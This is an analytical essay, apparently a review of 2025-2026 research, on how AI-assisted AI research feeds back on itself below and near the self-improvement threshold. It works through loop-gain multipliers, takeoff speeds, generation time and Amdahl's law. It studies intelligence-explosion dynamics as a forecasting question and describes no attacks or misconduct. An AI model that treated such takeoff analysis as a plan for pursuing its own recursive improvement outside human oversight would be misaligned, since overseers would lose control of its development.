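# Feedback from AI to AI research below the self-improvement threshold

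## AI that helps build AI, and the point where returns equal one

AI companies use their current models to write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next ones. The better models that result do more of this work in the next round, creating a feedback loop. People have disagreed for decades about where this loop leads. If each round of improvement leads to a larger one, AI progress will keep speeding up even if the companies stop hiring people and buying chips. If the improvements get smaller each round, the loop still speeds up progress, but progress does not keep accelerating on its own.

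AI already helps build AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tentatively conclude that this feedback is probably not yet strong enough to make AI research run away, though they think it is getting stronger. If AI research were close to running away, it might already be speeding up in a way that outsiders can measure, or the last years before the runaway might look much like the years before them. Anyone who counts on a warning needs to know which to expect, and answering that requires first defining "close".

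### Good's argument and its gap

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

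Good's premises do not justify the word "unquestionably". They establish that each machine can build a better successor, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and builds a successor that scores 110, which builds one that scores 115, which builds one that scores 117.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine improves on the last, but none ever reaches 120. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why real AI research might go this way: new ideas may become harder to find, and the feedback loop may run short of something AI cannot supply, such as computing power or data. They also object to the common assumption that fully automating AI research is enough for an explosion. Automation changes who does the research, but it does not determine how much improvement a given amount of research produces.

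*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reframed Good's claim as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. The paper quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who sees the key issue as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that, within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The thesis fails in the series above, where each gain is half the one before. Whether it holds for AI is an empirical question, which researchers have studied using a model borrowed from economics.

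### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe the growth of technology in general. Applied to AI, it relates two quantities. One is the software level, A: how much AI capability a given amount of computing power yields. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026 the training needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, so on that measure A rose 700-fold, or about nine and a half doublings. The other quantity is research effort, R, which combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and the computing power that experiments use up. The equation is

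growth of A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

where "growth of A" means the amount added per unit of time.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ were 1, twice the effort would give twice the progress. Usually it gives less, because people duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones run out, which Ord calls fishing out. If β were zero, a fixed team could raise A by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero the percentage shrinks each year. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress.

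Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, R^λ / A^β. The rate rises with research effort, R, and falls as the software level, A, increases. To keep the rate steady, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort supports λ/β doublings of the software level. This ratio, λ/β, is the returns parameter, r.

Suppose that λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so that r = 0.5, and that an AI company permanently quadruples its research effort. The growth rate doubles at once, because the square root of four is two. But faster progress uses up the accessible ideas sooner, which slows growth again. By the time the software level nears twice what it would otherwise have been, the growth rate is almost back to what it would have been without the extra effort, so two doublings of effort produce one doubling of software.

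### From r to the strength of the loop

The equation does not yet specify where research effort, R, comes from. In an ordinary industry, it comes from outside the technology being improved. Better seed, for example, does not add agronomists. In AI research, part of the effort comes from the AI software, whose level is A. Let the AI share, a, be the percentage by which research effort rises when the software level rises by one percent and everything else stays fixed. If software that is 10% better raises effort by about 4%, a is 0.4.

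Multiplying the two gives the loop gain, k = a × r, which is the fraction of an improvement that returns as further improvement after one pass round the loop. If a = 0.4 and r = 0.5, then k = 0.2, so a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 2% after one pass.

With staff and chips fixed, R grows in proportion to A^a, so the growth rate R^λ / A^β varies as A^(aλ−β). That rate rises as software improves only if aλ is greater than β, or equivalently if k is greater than 1, so the threshold for runaway growth is k = 1.

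Much of the debate concerns r alone, which is correct under full automation. If AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Effort then doubles whenever A does, so a equals 1 and k equals r. Chan and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They add that the doubling is clear when better software lets AI run on less compute, but more questionable when it makes AI smarter, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is equivalent to.

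Before full automation, r alone can be misleading. An r of 1.5 would mean a runaway if AI did everything, but with a at 0.4 the loop gain is only 0.6, and r would have to reach 2.5 to bring it to one. Even after the last human researcher leaves, a may stay below 1, because experiments still need computing power and a fixed stock of chips can limit progress however many automated researchers there are. The share of work that AI performs is also a poor guide to a. The 80% of code that AI writes at Anthropic does not make a equal to 0.8, because writing code is only one part of research and a measures how much total effort responds to better software.

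### Below, at and above the threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example with full automation and a fixed stock of chips. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can now run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the eighteen. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which means the loop gain is below one (about 0.63 for these numbers).

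Suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The first doubling takes two months, the second one and a half, and the third a little over one. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The loop gain here is about 1.7. The exact balance, k = 1, lies between the two cases. There, the number of papers required doubles each time, and every doubling takes two months.

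Nobody expects progress to become infinite. Ord shows that this would require the generation time, the time for one pass round the loop, to shrink towards zero. If training a new model always takes some minimum time, progress above the threshold can still outrun any steady exponential, but it stays finite. Chan and colleagues also point out that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits, so the loop gain need not stay above one. Crossing the threshold therefore starts an acceleration of unknown length, which may be brief.

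Progress can continue even when the loop gain is below one. It fades in the first toy case because the chips and staff are fixed. In reality, staff and computing power have been growing fast. As long as that continues, a loop below the threshold multiplies the rate of progress they would sustain by themselves, eventually by a factor of 1/(1 − k).

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, but warns that the comparison is not an argument about AI. The reactor's behavior depended on how many new neutrons each neutron produced, on average, through the fissions it caused. In Chicago on December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Fermi then ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches, which raised that average to 1.0006. This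 time the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down.

### Other meanings of k, r and "returns"

The literature uses these letters inconsistently, and confusing their meanings can make a calculation wrong. Yudkowsky's k, which applies a reactor's multiplication number to minds, is closely related to the loop gain. In the equations of Ord and of Chan and colleagues, k is just a constant of proportionality.

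The risk of confusion is greater with r, because its definitions agree at the threshold but differ elsewhere. Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, the power to which A is raised once AI does all the research. Like λ/β, this exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. But when λ = 1 and β = 2, λ/β is 0.5 and Ord's r is zero. Forethought counts doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research, which equals λ/β when research effort has been growing at a steady percentage. Chan and colleagues use λ/β, but they count only research labour and hold computing power roughly constant, so any shortage of chips for experiments already lowers their r. Multiplying this r by an AI share that also allows for scarce chips would count the shortage twice.

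From here on, r is λ/β for the combined research effort, and k is the loop gain. "Returns below one" means k < 1, which is the same as r < 1 only when a = 1.

### Slow and fast takeoff

People were arguing about warning signs before these equations existed, mostly in the debate over slow and fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI's effects build up visibly over years, so research and perhaps the whole economy are already moving unusually fast before superhuman AI arrives. In a fast takeoff, most of the change comes abruptly after a threshold, and the years before it can look fairly ordinary.

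More exact definitions measure different things. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, records two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration: decades or centuries for a slow one, minutes to days for a fast one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends the slow view, goes by the order of events. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would hardly count as slow by Bostrom's definition, and the essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* similarly objects to the name "slow takeoff". It describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with no sudden jump.

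Christiano's test also measures economic output, whereas the loop runs through research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help an AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that most economic work requires, and allow that the narrow ones could accelerate first. World output could then stay on trend while the loop neared its threshold. The acceleration the equation describes would appear first in the growth rate of A.

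## How a feedback loop multiplies progress when returns are below one

The factor 1/(1 − k) follows from three starting points: a single lasting improvement, outside inputs that keep growing, and outside inputs that stay constant. It multiplies a different quantity in each case.

### A single lasting improvement

Suppose an AI company permanently enlarges its staff, and the extra people alone would eventually put its software 10% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If k is 0.5, the better software contributes enough to the research to add a further 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The total approaches a limit of 20%, twice the original gain.

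For each unit of initial improvement, the total is

S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying every term of the series S = 1 + k + k² + … by k gives the same series without its leading 1, so kS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the terms do not shrink, so the series has no finite total. Adding percentages this way is accurate only when they are small, but the same sum works for large improvements if it counts doublings instead.

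The source of the gain has to be permanent. If the company gets a rival's algorithm and nothing else changes, its software jumps ahead, but it also has fewer easy ideas left to find. Its lead over where it would otherwise have been then shrinks towards zero. Feedback with k below one slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.

### Outside inputs that keep growing

AI companies add staff and chips every year. These outside inputs alone would raise research effort at some rate n. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* defines r so that, without feedback, software improves at a rate of r × n.

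With feedback, software adds to research effort as well. If g is the steady growth rate of the software level, A, effort grows at n + a × g, and so

g = r × (n + a × g)

Moving the terms with g to one side gives g × (1 − a × r) = r × n. Since a × r is k,

g = r × n / (1 − k)

If n = 30% a year, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, then k = 0.4. Software would improve by 24% a year without feedback and by 40% with it. The 40% rate is consistent because software growing that fast adds 20 percentage points to the growth of effort, raising it from 30% to 50%, and 0.8 times 50% is 40%.

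A loop below the threshold therefore speeds up progress, but only to a limit. The rate of progress rises from 24% to 40% a year over a period that depends on k, then stays at 40% for as long as outside inputs keep growing at 30%.

### Outside inputs that stand still

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and nothing else is scarce. Then a is 1, k equals r, and research effort is proportional to A. The research equation becomes

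growth of A = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1−(β−λ))

We can solve the equation by trying a power of time, A = t^p. The left side is then proportional to t^(p−1) and the right side to t^(p−p(β−λ)). The exponents match when p = 1/(β − λ). If a fixed human team did the work instead, effort would not depend on A, and the same steps would give p = 1/β. Feedback therefore multiplies the exponent by β/(β − λ), which equals 1/(1 − r).

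Growth as t^p is not exponential, because its percentage growth rate is p/t, which halves every time the elapsed time doubles. A larger p raises this rate at every date, but the rate still falls towards zero. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out".

In the first of Forethought's toy cases, the growing AI workforce takes 2, 3 and 4.5 months for its first three doublings of software efficiency. A lone researcher writing one paper a month would take 2, 6 and 18 months. With r at 0.63, feedback multiplies the exponent by 2.7, from 0.63 to 1.7. After a little over two years, the lone researcher has made software 8 times as efficient, and the growing workforce about 32 times. The growing workforce also slows down, and its sixth doubling takes 15 months.

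### How the multiplier rises with k

| Loop gain k | Multiplier 1/(1 − k) | Yearly software growth, if 20% without feedback | Multiplier if k is really 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 25% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 2.04 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 60% | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 200% | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,000% | no finite value |

Halfway to the threshold, at k = 0.5, the loop only doubles the rate of progress. Most of the increase comes in the last tenth of the way, where the formula is also least useful for forecasting. At k = 0.3 the multiplier is 1.43, and an error of 0.05 in k moves it to 1.33 or 1.54, which hardly matters. At k = 0.9 the same error moves it from 10 to 6.7 or 20. The effect depends on the size of the error relative to the remaining gap, 1 − k, and 0.05 is half of the gap at 0.9.

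The error in the multiplier is also lopsided. If k is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95, the average multiplier is about 13, although the multiplier at the average k is 10. Since k is a product, a percentage error in one of its factors causes the same percentage error in k. Someone who estimates k at 0.9, but whose figure for r may be 10% too high or too low, can conclude only that the multiplier is between about 5 and 100.

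A high multiplier also requires k to stay constant. At k = 0.5 the first four terms of the series supply 94% of the total, but at k = 0.9 they supply only 34%, so k has to stay constant for many more rounds. Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why it might fall. First, AI may improve only one part of a system. Suppose running a model involves two processes that each use compute, and AI research reduces the compute needed for just one of them. Once that process uses almost none, further improvements to it barely change the total compute, and the loop weakens. Second, some improvements have a low ceiling. Code that already gets 50% of the possible work out of a chip can become at most twice as efficient.

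### Davidson's formula

Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Full automation of AI R&D probably yields a large speed up* that fully automating AI research would greatly accelerate progress even if it did not cause runaway progress. In the comments, Tom Davidson calculated that the feedback loop would contribute a factor of 1/(1 − α × r) to this speedup.

Alpha (α) is the weight of labour relative to computing power in research. Davidson assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which research effort equals labour^α × compute^(1−α). One percent more labour then raises effort by α percent. Once AI supplies all the labour, software that is 1% better amounts to 1% more labour, so the AI share, a, equals α. Davidson's α × r is therefore the loop gain under full automation.

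In his main example, the loop triples the rate of progress, so α × r is two-thirds. He weights labour and compute equally, which puts r at about 1.33, so only the scarcity of compute keeps this loop below the threshold.

One reader of the comment doubted that compute should be left out of the loop, since the point of running experiments is to get better AI labour. Davidson agreed that experiments improve software and that better software then supplies more of the cognitive labour. But if a company uses extra chips to run AI researchers, they improve the software, which lets the same chips run still more researchers. If it uses the chips for experiments, the software also improves, but better software does not produce more chips for experiments.

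That reply may be too strict. Another commenter suggested that automated coding could make experiments far more efficient, so that the same chips could run more of them. To the extent that this happens, better software increases the supply of experiments, and the loop gain is higher than α × r.

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* later turned the comment into an online tool, which uses a single number, r_cog, for α × r. The tool assumes that computing power keeps growing at a constant percentage rate after automation, so its multiplier applies to a steady growth rate. It also accounts for the switch from human researchers, whose number grows only as fast as companies can hire, to AI researchers, whose number grows with the stock of chips. If the stock of chips grows faster than staff did, n rises, and progress would be faster even if the loop gain were zero.

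### Why a large uplift can go with a weak loop

Surveys of AI's effect on research usually ask how much more people get done with today's AI than with none. This is the direct uplift, the immediate gain in research effort before any feedback. The loop gain instead depends on how much research effort would rise if the AI got slightly better.

Researchers at a hypothetical company spend two-thirds of their time writing code. An AI system then takes over all of it, working instantly and without mistakes. The researchers can now spend all their time on the remaining third of the job, so research effort triples. But a better AI would add almost nothing, because the coding already takes no time and the AI cannot do the rest. If a is 0.05 and r is 1, k is 0.05 and the multiplier is 1.05. The rate of progress jumps when the system arrives, then falls back to within about 5% of its old level as the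 easier ideas run out. The software level stays about three times as high as it would have been, but its lead grows much more slowly than it did at first.

If a company replaces each of its 1,000 researchers with one AI system that does the same work at the same pace, nothing changes on the first day, so the direct uplift is zero. But once the software becomes 10% more efficient, the same chips can run 1,100 of these systems. If nothing else is scarce, a is 1. With r at 0.8, k is also 0.8, and the company's progress eventually becomes five times as fast, as long as it adds chips as fast as it used to add staff.

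Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also separates the two effects. It simulates what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. It uses one parameter for the immediate speed-up, with a range of 2 to 32 and a median of 8, and another for the returns to research, and a high value for the first does not imply a high value for the second.

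Cunningham and colleagues apply the distinction to a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. To convert this into a loop gain, they measure the AI progress behind it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence for any uplift was inconclusive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They calculate that the loop would reach its threshold at 15% per point, so even a fourfold uplift implies a k of only about 0.6. They think the survey answers are very likely too high, which would make k lower. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones did.

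The same care applies to any measured acceleration, because k cannot be inferred from the speedup alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a November 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. In the table, a doubling corresponds to k = 0.5. But a burst of direct uplift could double the rate for a while with k close to zero, and if the loop has not had time to take full effect, k could be well above 0.5. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates from the report to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which depends on k.

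### Several loops at once

AI progress feeds on itself through hardware and revenue as well as through better software. AI can help design more efficient chips, which then run more AI. It also earns money, which AI companies spend on more chips and data. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, worked out when such loops together make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

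Cunningham and colleagues write the condition out for a simple case with three channels:

- More capable AI does better research, which improves the software.
- More capable AI brings in money, which buys computing power and data for training the next model.
- More capable AI brings in money, which buys computing power for running experiments and AI researchers, which improves the software.

Each channel has its own loop gain, which is the product of the strengths of its links. Growth is explosive if the three gains add up to more than one. With gains of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, each channel alone would be well below that threshold, but together they return 1.1 units of improvement for every unit that goes in.

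The gains also add when the total stays below one. Gains of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 add up to 0.8, which gives a multiplier of 5. Multiplying the three channels' separate multipliers would give only 2.6, because this leaves out improvements that return through one channel and then go out again through another.

The gains from the three channels can simply be added here because all three pass through the AI's capability. If better software helped only software research and better chips helped only chip research, two loops with gains of 0.6 each would stay below the threshold however long they ran. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give a general condition for any arrangement, using a matrix of how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other. Growth is explosive if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which a balanced improvement in all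 the inputs is multiplied in one round of feedback.

The loops differ greatly in strength. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by the same economists, reports that ideas have been getting harder to find much more slowly in computer hardware than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research therefore moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. Their model of the whole economy has the same steep curve as the table, so enough automation to double the growth rate takes the economy most of the way to an explosion. These results assume that work only humans can do never becomes a bottleneck. If it does, adding more AI workers achieves less and less, and the loops weaken as they run, unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough to compensate.

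Counting the revenue loop changes what qualifies as an outside input. Take the company from before, with outside inputs growing at 30% a year, a loop gain of 0.4 and software improving by 40% a year. Suppose 20 of the 30 percentage points of input growth came from customers who paid for better AI. Those 20 points belong to a loop, so only 10 points are really outside inputs, the AI share is 1 instead of 0.5, and the loop gain is 0.8. The formula still gives growth of 40% a year, so observing the growth rate isn't enough to tell which description is right. But if the company raises the growth of its outside inputs by 5 percentage points, software growth eventually rises by about 7 points under the first description and by 20 under the second.

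It is unclear whether the money AI companies spend is an outside input or part of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors still supply most of it. But investors decide how much to put in partly by looking at how capable the models are becoming, and if better models reliably bring in more investment, that money is part of the loop too. Cunningham and colleagues include how financing costs respond to capabilities among the figures they would like AI companies to publish.

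## How long the extra speed takes to build up

The multiplier 1/(1 − k) is a long-run value. An AI company could reach a loop gain k of 0.9 this year and still be far from the tenfold rate of progress that the formula gives, because the loop has to repeat many times first. The speedup of a company near the threshold therefore depends on both k and how long the company has been there.

### From the research equation to a speed-up

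The research equation gives the growth rate of software as g = R^λ / A^β. In percentage terms, g rises by λ times the growth of research effort and falls by β times the growth of software. Effort grows at n + a × g, and a × λ equals β × k, so

percentage growth of g = λ × (n + a × g) − β × g = λn − β(1 − k)g

Without feedback, k is zero and g settles at λn/β, where the two terms cancel. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same balance to infer the returns to research from observed growth rates. Let u be the speed-up, meaning g divided by this no-feedback rate. Then

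du/dt = λn × u × [1 − (1 − k)u]

The speed-up keeps growing until the bracket reaches zero, which happens when u equals the long-run multiplier, 1/(1 − k). Growing outside inputs raise the rate of progress by λn a year, while the rising difficulty of new ideas lowers it. Below the threshold, feedback offsets only part of that difficulty, so feedback alone cannot make the rate of progress grow faster than λn a year, however close k is to one.

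If outside inputs triple every year, n is about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. If λ is 0.5, λn is 0.55, and the rate of progress can rise by a factor of at most 1.73 in a year. The table uses these values and assumes that k jumps from zero to a new level and stays there.

| Loop gain k after the jump | Speed-up after 1 year | Speed-up after 3 years | Long-run speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.68 | 2 |
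| 0.9 | 1.61 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.72 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 5.2 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 1.87 | 9.0 | no limit |

After one year, research is about as fast with a loop gain (k) of 0.9 as with 0.99, and only slightly faster with 1.1, although the long-run values differ greatly. Higher multipliers also take longer to reach. Getting to 90% of the long-run value takes four years at k = 0.5, eight years at 0.9 and twelve at 0.99.

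All of these times are longer when outside inputs grow more slowly. In the earlier example, the company's inputs grow at 30% a year, k is 0.4, and software growth eventually rises from 24% a year to 40%. With λ at 0.5, the company would need about twelve years to reach 36%.

### A steady climb to the threshold

A jump in k is an extreme case. Suppose instead that k rises linearly from 0 to 1 over T years. Forethought treats how suddenly research becomes AI-driven as a separate question from whether progress then accelerates, and T is one way to measure that suddenness.

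The equation is easier to solve for 1/u than for u:

d(1/u)/dt = λn × [(1 − k) − 1/u]

So 1/u is always moving towards 1 − k, and it closes the gap at a rate of λn. With k = t/T and no speed-up at the start, the solution is

1/u = 1 − t/T + (1 − e^(−λnt)) / (λnT)

At the moment of crossing, t equals T and the first two terms cancel. Writing x for λnT, the speed-up at the threshold is

u = x / (1 − e^(−x))

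| x = λnT | Speed-up at the threshold | Length of the climb if λ = 1 | Length of the climb if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| 1 | 1.58 | 11 months | 3 years |
| 3 | 3.16 | 2.7 years | 9 years |
| 5 | 5.03 | 4.5 years | 15 years |

The last two columns use an assumed value of 1.1 for n. Progress at the threshold would be 1.6 to 3.4 times as fast after a three-year climb and 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast after a one-year climb, depending on λ.

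These figures are calculated from the model, and they pass some simple checks. As T shrinks to zero, u approaches 1, as it should when feedback has had no time to act. For a very slow climb, u grows roughly in proportion to T, so it has no fixed upper limit. It also never exceeds e^x, the result of growing at the maximum rate of λn for the whole period. At x = 1, that bound is 2.72, and solving the equation numerically in small steps gives the same 1.58.

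An n of 1.1 has some support in data, because it lies between the estimated growth rates of research labour and of total computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9. Since the chips also improved, its computing power about quadrupled each year. But the share used for research and training, rather than for serving customers, fell to about half in 2025, so research computing grew more slowly than the total that year. Tadepalli estimates that research labour at frontier companies grew more slowly too, at about 2.4-fold a year.

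Other measures give a similar range. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If λ is 0.5 and the climb takes three years, raising input growth from 2.4-fold to fourfold raises the speed-up at the threshold only from 1.8 to 2.4.

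Two things could make n smaller than these figures imply. The top companies have been expanding partly by taking a growing share of the world's chips, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on total chip production once that share is large. Counting the money for new chips as part of the feedback loop also raises k but lowers n, so the higher long-run multiplier takes longer to reach.

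The uncertainty about λ matters more and produces most of the spread in the table. When growth is steady, the growth rates of research effort and software can be used to estimate the ratio λ/β, but not λ itself. Two companies could have the same returns parameter, and even the same loop gain, while one builds up speed three times as fast as the other. Separating λ from β requires observing how progress responds when research effort departs from its usual growth. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns away from steady growth as work still to be done. The range from 0.3 to 1 is therefore an assumption about how much duplication reduces the benefit of parallel research.

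The formula also leaves out direct uplift, which can occur each time AI takes over a research task. Tripling effort with λ at 0.5 makes progress 1.73 times as fast on the first day, even without feedback. If λn is 0.55, the speed-up then fades to 1.16 after two years. An observer could therefore measure much more acceleration than the formula gives, and the limit of λn a year would not apply to the part that comes from direct uplift.

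### What happens at the crossing

Every term in the equation stays finite when k reaches one. The rate of progress is then growing at exactly λn a year, only slightly faster than just before. The infinite value of 1/(1 − k) describes the speed-up that would eventually build up if k stayed at one forever. It doesn't determine how fast progress is when k first reaches one.

The speedup is therefore easier to notice if k rises to one slowly. With λ at 0.5 and n at 1.1, a ten-year rise makes progress 5.5 times as fast by the time k reaches one, which would be hard to miss. A one-year rise makes it 1.3 times as fast, which could easily be mistaken for a good year. One reason to expect a short rise is that automating research may do little until AI can do the last remaining tasks.

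Progress can accelerate sharply soon after k crosses the threshold, even if it has sped up little by then. With k still rising at the same pace, the model's rate of progress becomes infinite about 1.3 years after the crossing if the climb to the threshold took one year, and about 1.7 years after if it took three. Real progress would hit some other limit first, but in both cases most of the model's predicted acceleration comes after the threshold.

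Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each improvement takes time to feed back into research. The model's "reproduction number" corresponds to k. A small extra improvement fades below the threshold and grows above it, and the rate at which it does so passes smoothly through zero at the threshold. Burtsev therefore argues that a newly self-amplifying process may at first be hard to tell from ordinary acceleration. Fast progress doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed, since a company can get it by spending more on research while the reproduction number stays below one.

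Burtsev's simulations measure capability on an abstract scale and compare each scenario with a world without feedback, which takes 24 years to reach a first milestone and 96 to reach a second. In one scenario, the reproduction number never reaches one, yet feedback brings the first milestone forward by almost 3 years and the second by 22. In another, the number rises modestly above one, with no obvious takeoff when it does, and falls back below one well before the first milestone, which arrives after about 13 years. Burtsev chose the strength of feedback to illustrate different kinds of behavior, so the dates are not forecasts.

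### Generation time

The equation for u also assumes that a pass round the loop takes no time. In practice, someone has to turn an improvement into a working system before that system can help. Ord calls the time a pass takes the "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactors.

The reactor in Chicago shows how much the length of a generation matters. It produced 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Each doubling took about 1,160 generations, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second. If an AI loop returned 1.0006 units of improvement for each unit put in, but each generation took three months, it would need about 290 years to double a small initial gain, assuming no growth in outside inputs.

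Ord distinguishes generation time, the length of one round, from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but the first completes twice as many rounds in the same time. If the generation time is fixed, or never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date.

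The minimum time depends on which part of AI development the loop runs through. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software it uses to operate tools, to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Improvements to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, take months. The fastest loops don't remove the need for the slower ones, because they change only a small part of the system. An agent can redesign its tools many times in a day, but Ord expects the gains to level off quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Experiments add further delay, because a test of a new training method has to run long enough to show whether the method works.

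Training time can be shortened, however. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought notes that training a leading model took about three months, while leading companies released new ones every one to two years. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided it can split the work across enough chips. But it can't also use that gain to make the model more capable.

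Forethought estimates how much retraining slows acceleration in a loop already above the threshold. With its median assumptions and no need for retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to shorten its training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. This assumes that training runs shorten gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly while training still takes 100 days, acceleration takes about three times as long in Forethought's simple simulations. If training runs start at 30 days, it takes about twice as long.

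Generation time limits how much of the multiplier can appear during the approach to the threshold. Three years is enough time for twelve three-month rounds but only three one-year rounds. Even if k were 0.9 for the whole period, one unit of improvement would grow to at most 3.4 units after three rounds and 7.5 after twelve, compared with 10 in the long run.

A delay can also enter the equation for u directly, if research effort depends on how fast software was improving one generation earlier. In a three-year climb with λ at 0.5 and n at 1.1, the speed-up at the threshold is 2.0 without a delay. A numerical solution gives about 1.8 with a generation time of six months, the value Burtsev uses, and about 1.7 with one year. The delay makes the speed-up before the threshold somewhat smaller, but in this example it matters less than the length of the climb or the value of λ.

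If k stays constant and below one, a shorter generation time makes the extra speed arrive sooner but does not raise its long-run level, which depends only on k. When k is above one, the extra speed has no long-run level, and generation time limits how fast progress can compound. In Burtsev's model, however much a company spends on research, small gains cannot grow faster than ln(k)/τ a year, where τ is the generation time in years. With k = 1.1 and a generation time of six months, this limit is about 19% a year. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage where models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

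## Why automating part of research may add little until the last tasks

How quickly the loop gain rises depends on the AI share, a, which can stay low even while AI takes over most of the work. This is because the tasks in AI research depend on one another, which makes them what economists call complements. Someone has to think of a new training method, write the code for it, run an experiment and judge whether the result will hold in a larger model. A company that can do three of these steps almost instantly still has to wait for the fourth.

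### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described a limit on the gain from speeding up one part of a program. If a part that takes up a fraction f of the running time becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

times as fast. Making 80% of a program ten times as fast makes the whole program 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the speed-up would stop at 5, because the other 20% takes as long as before. For any f, the limit is 1/(1 − f).

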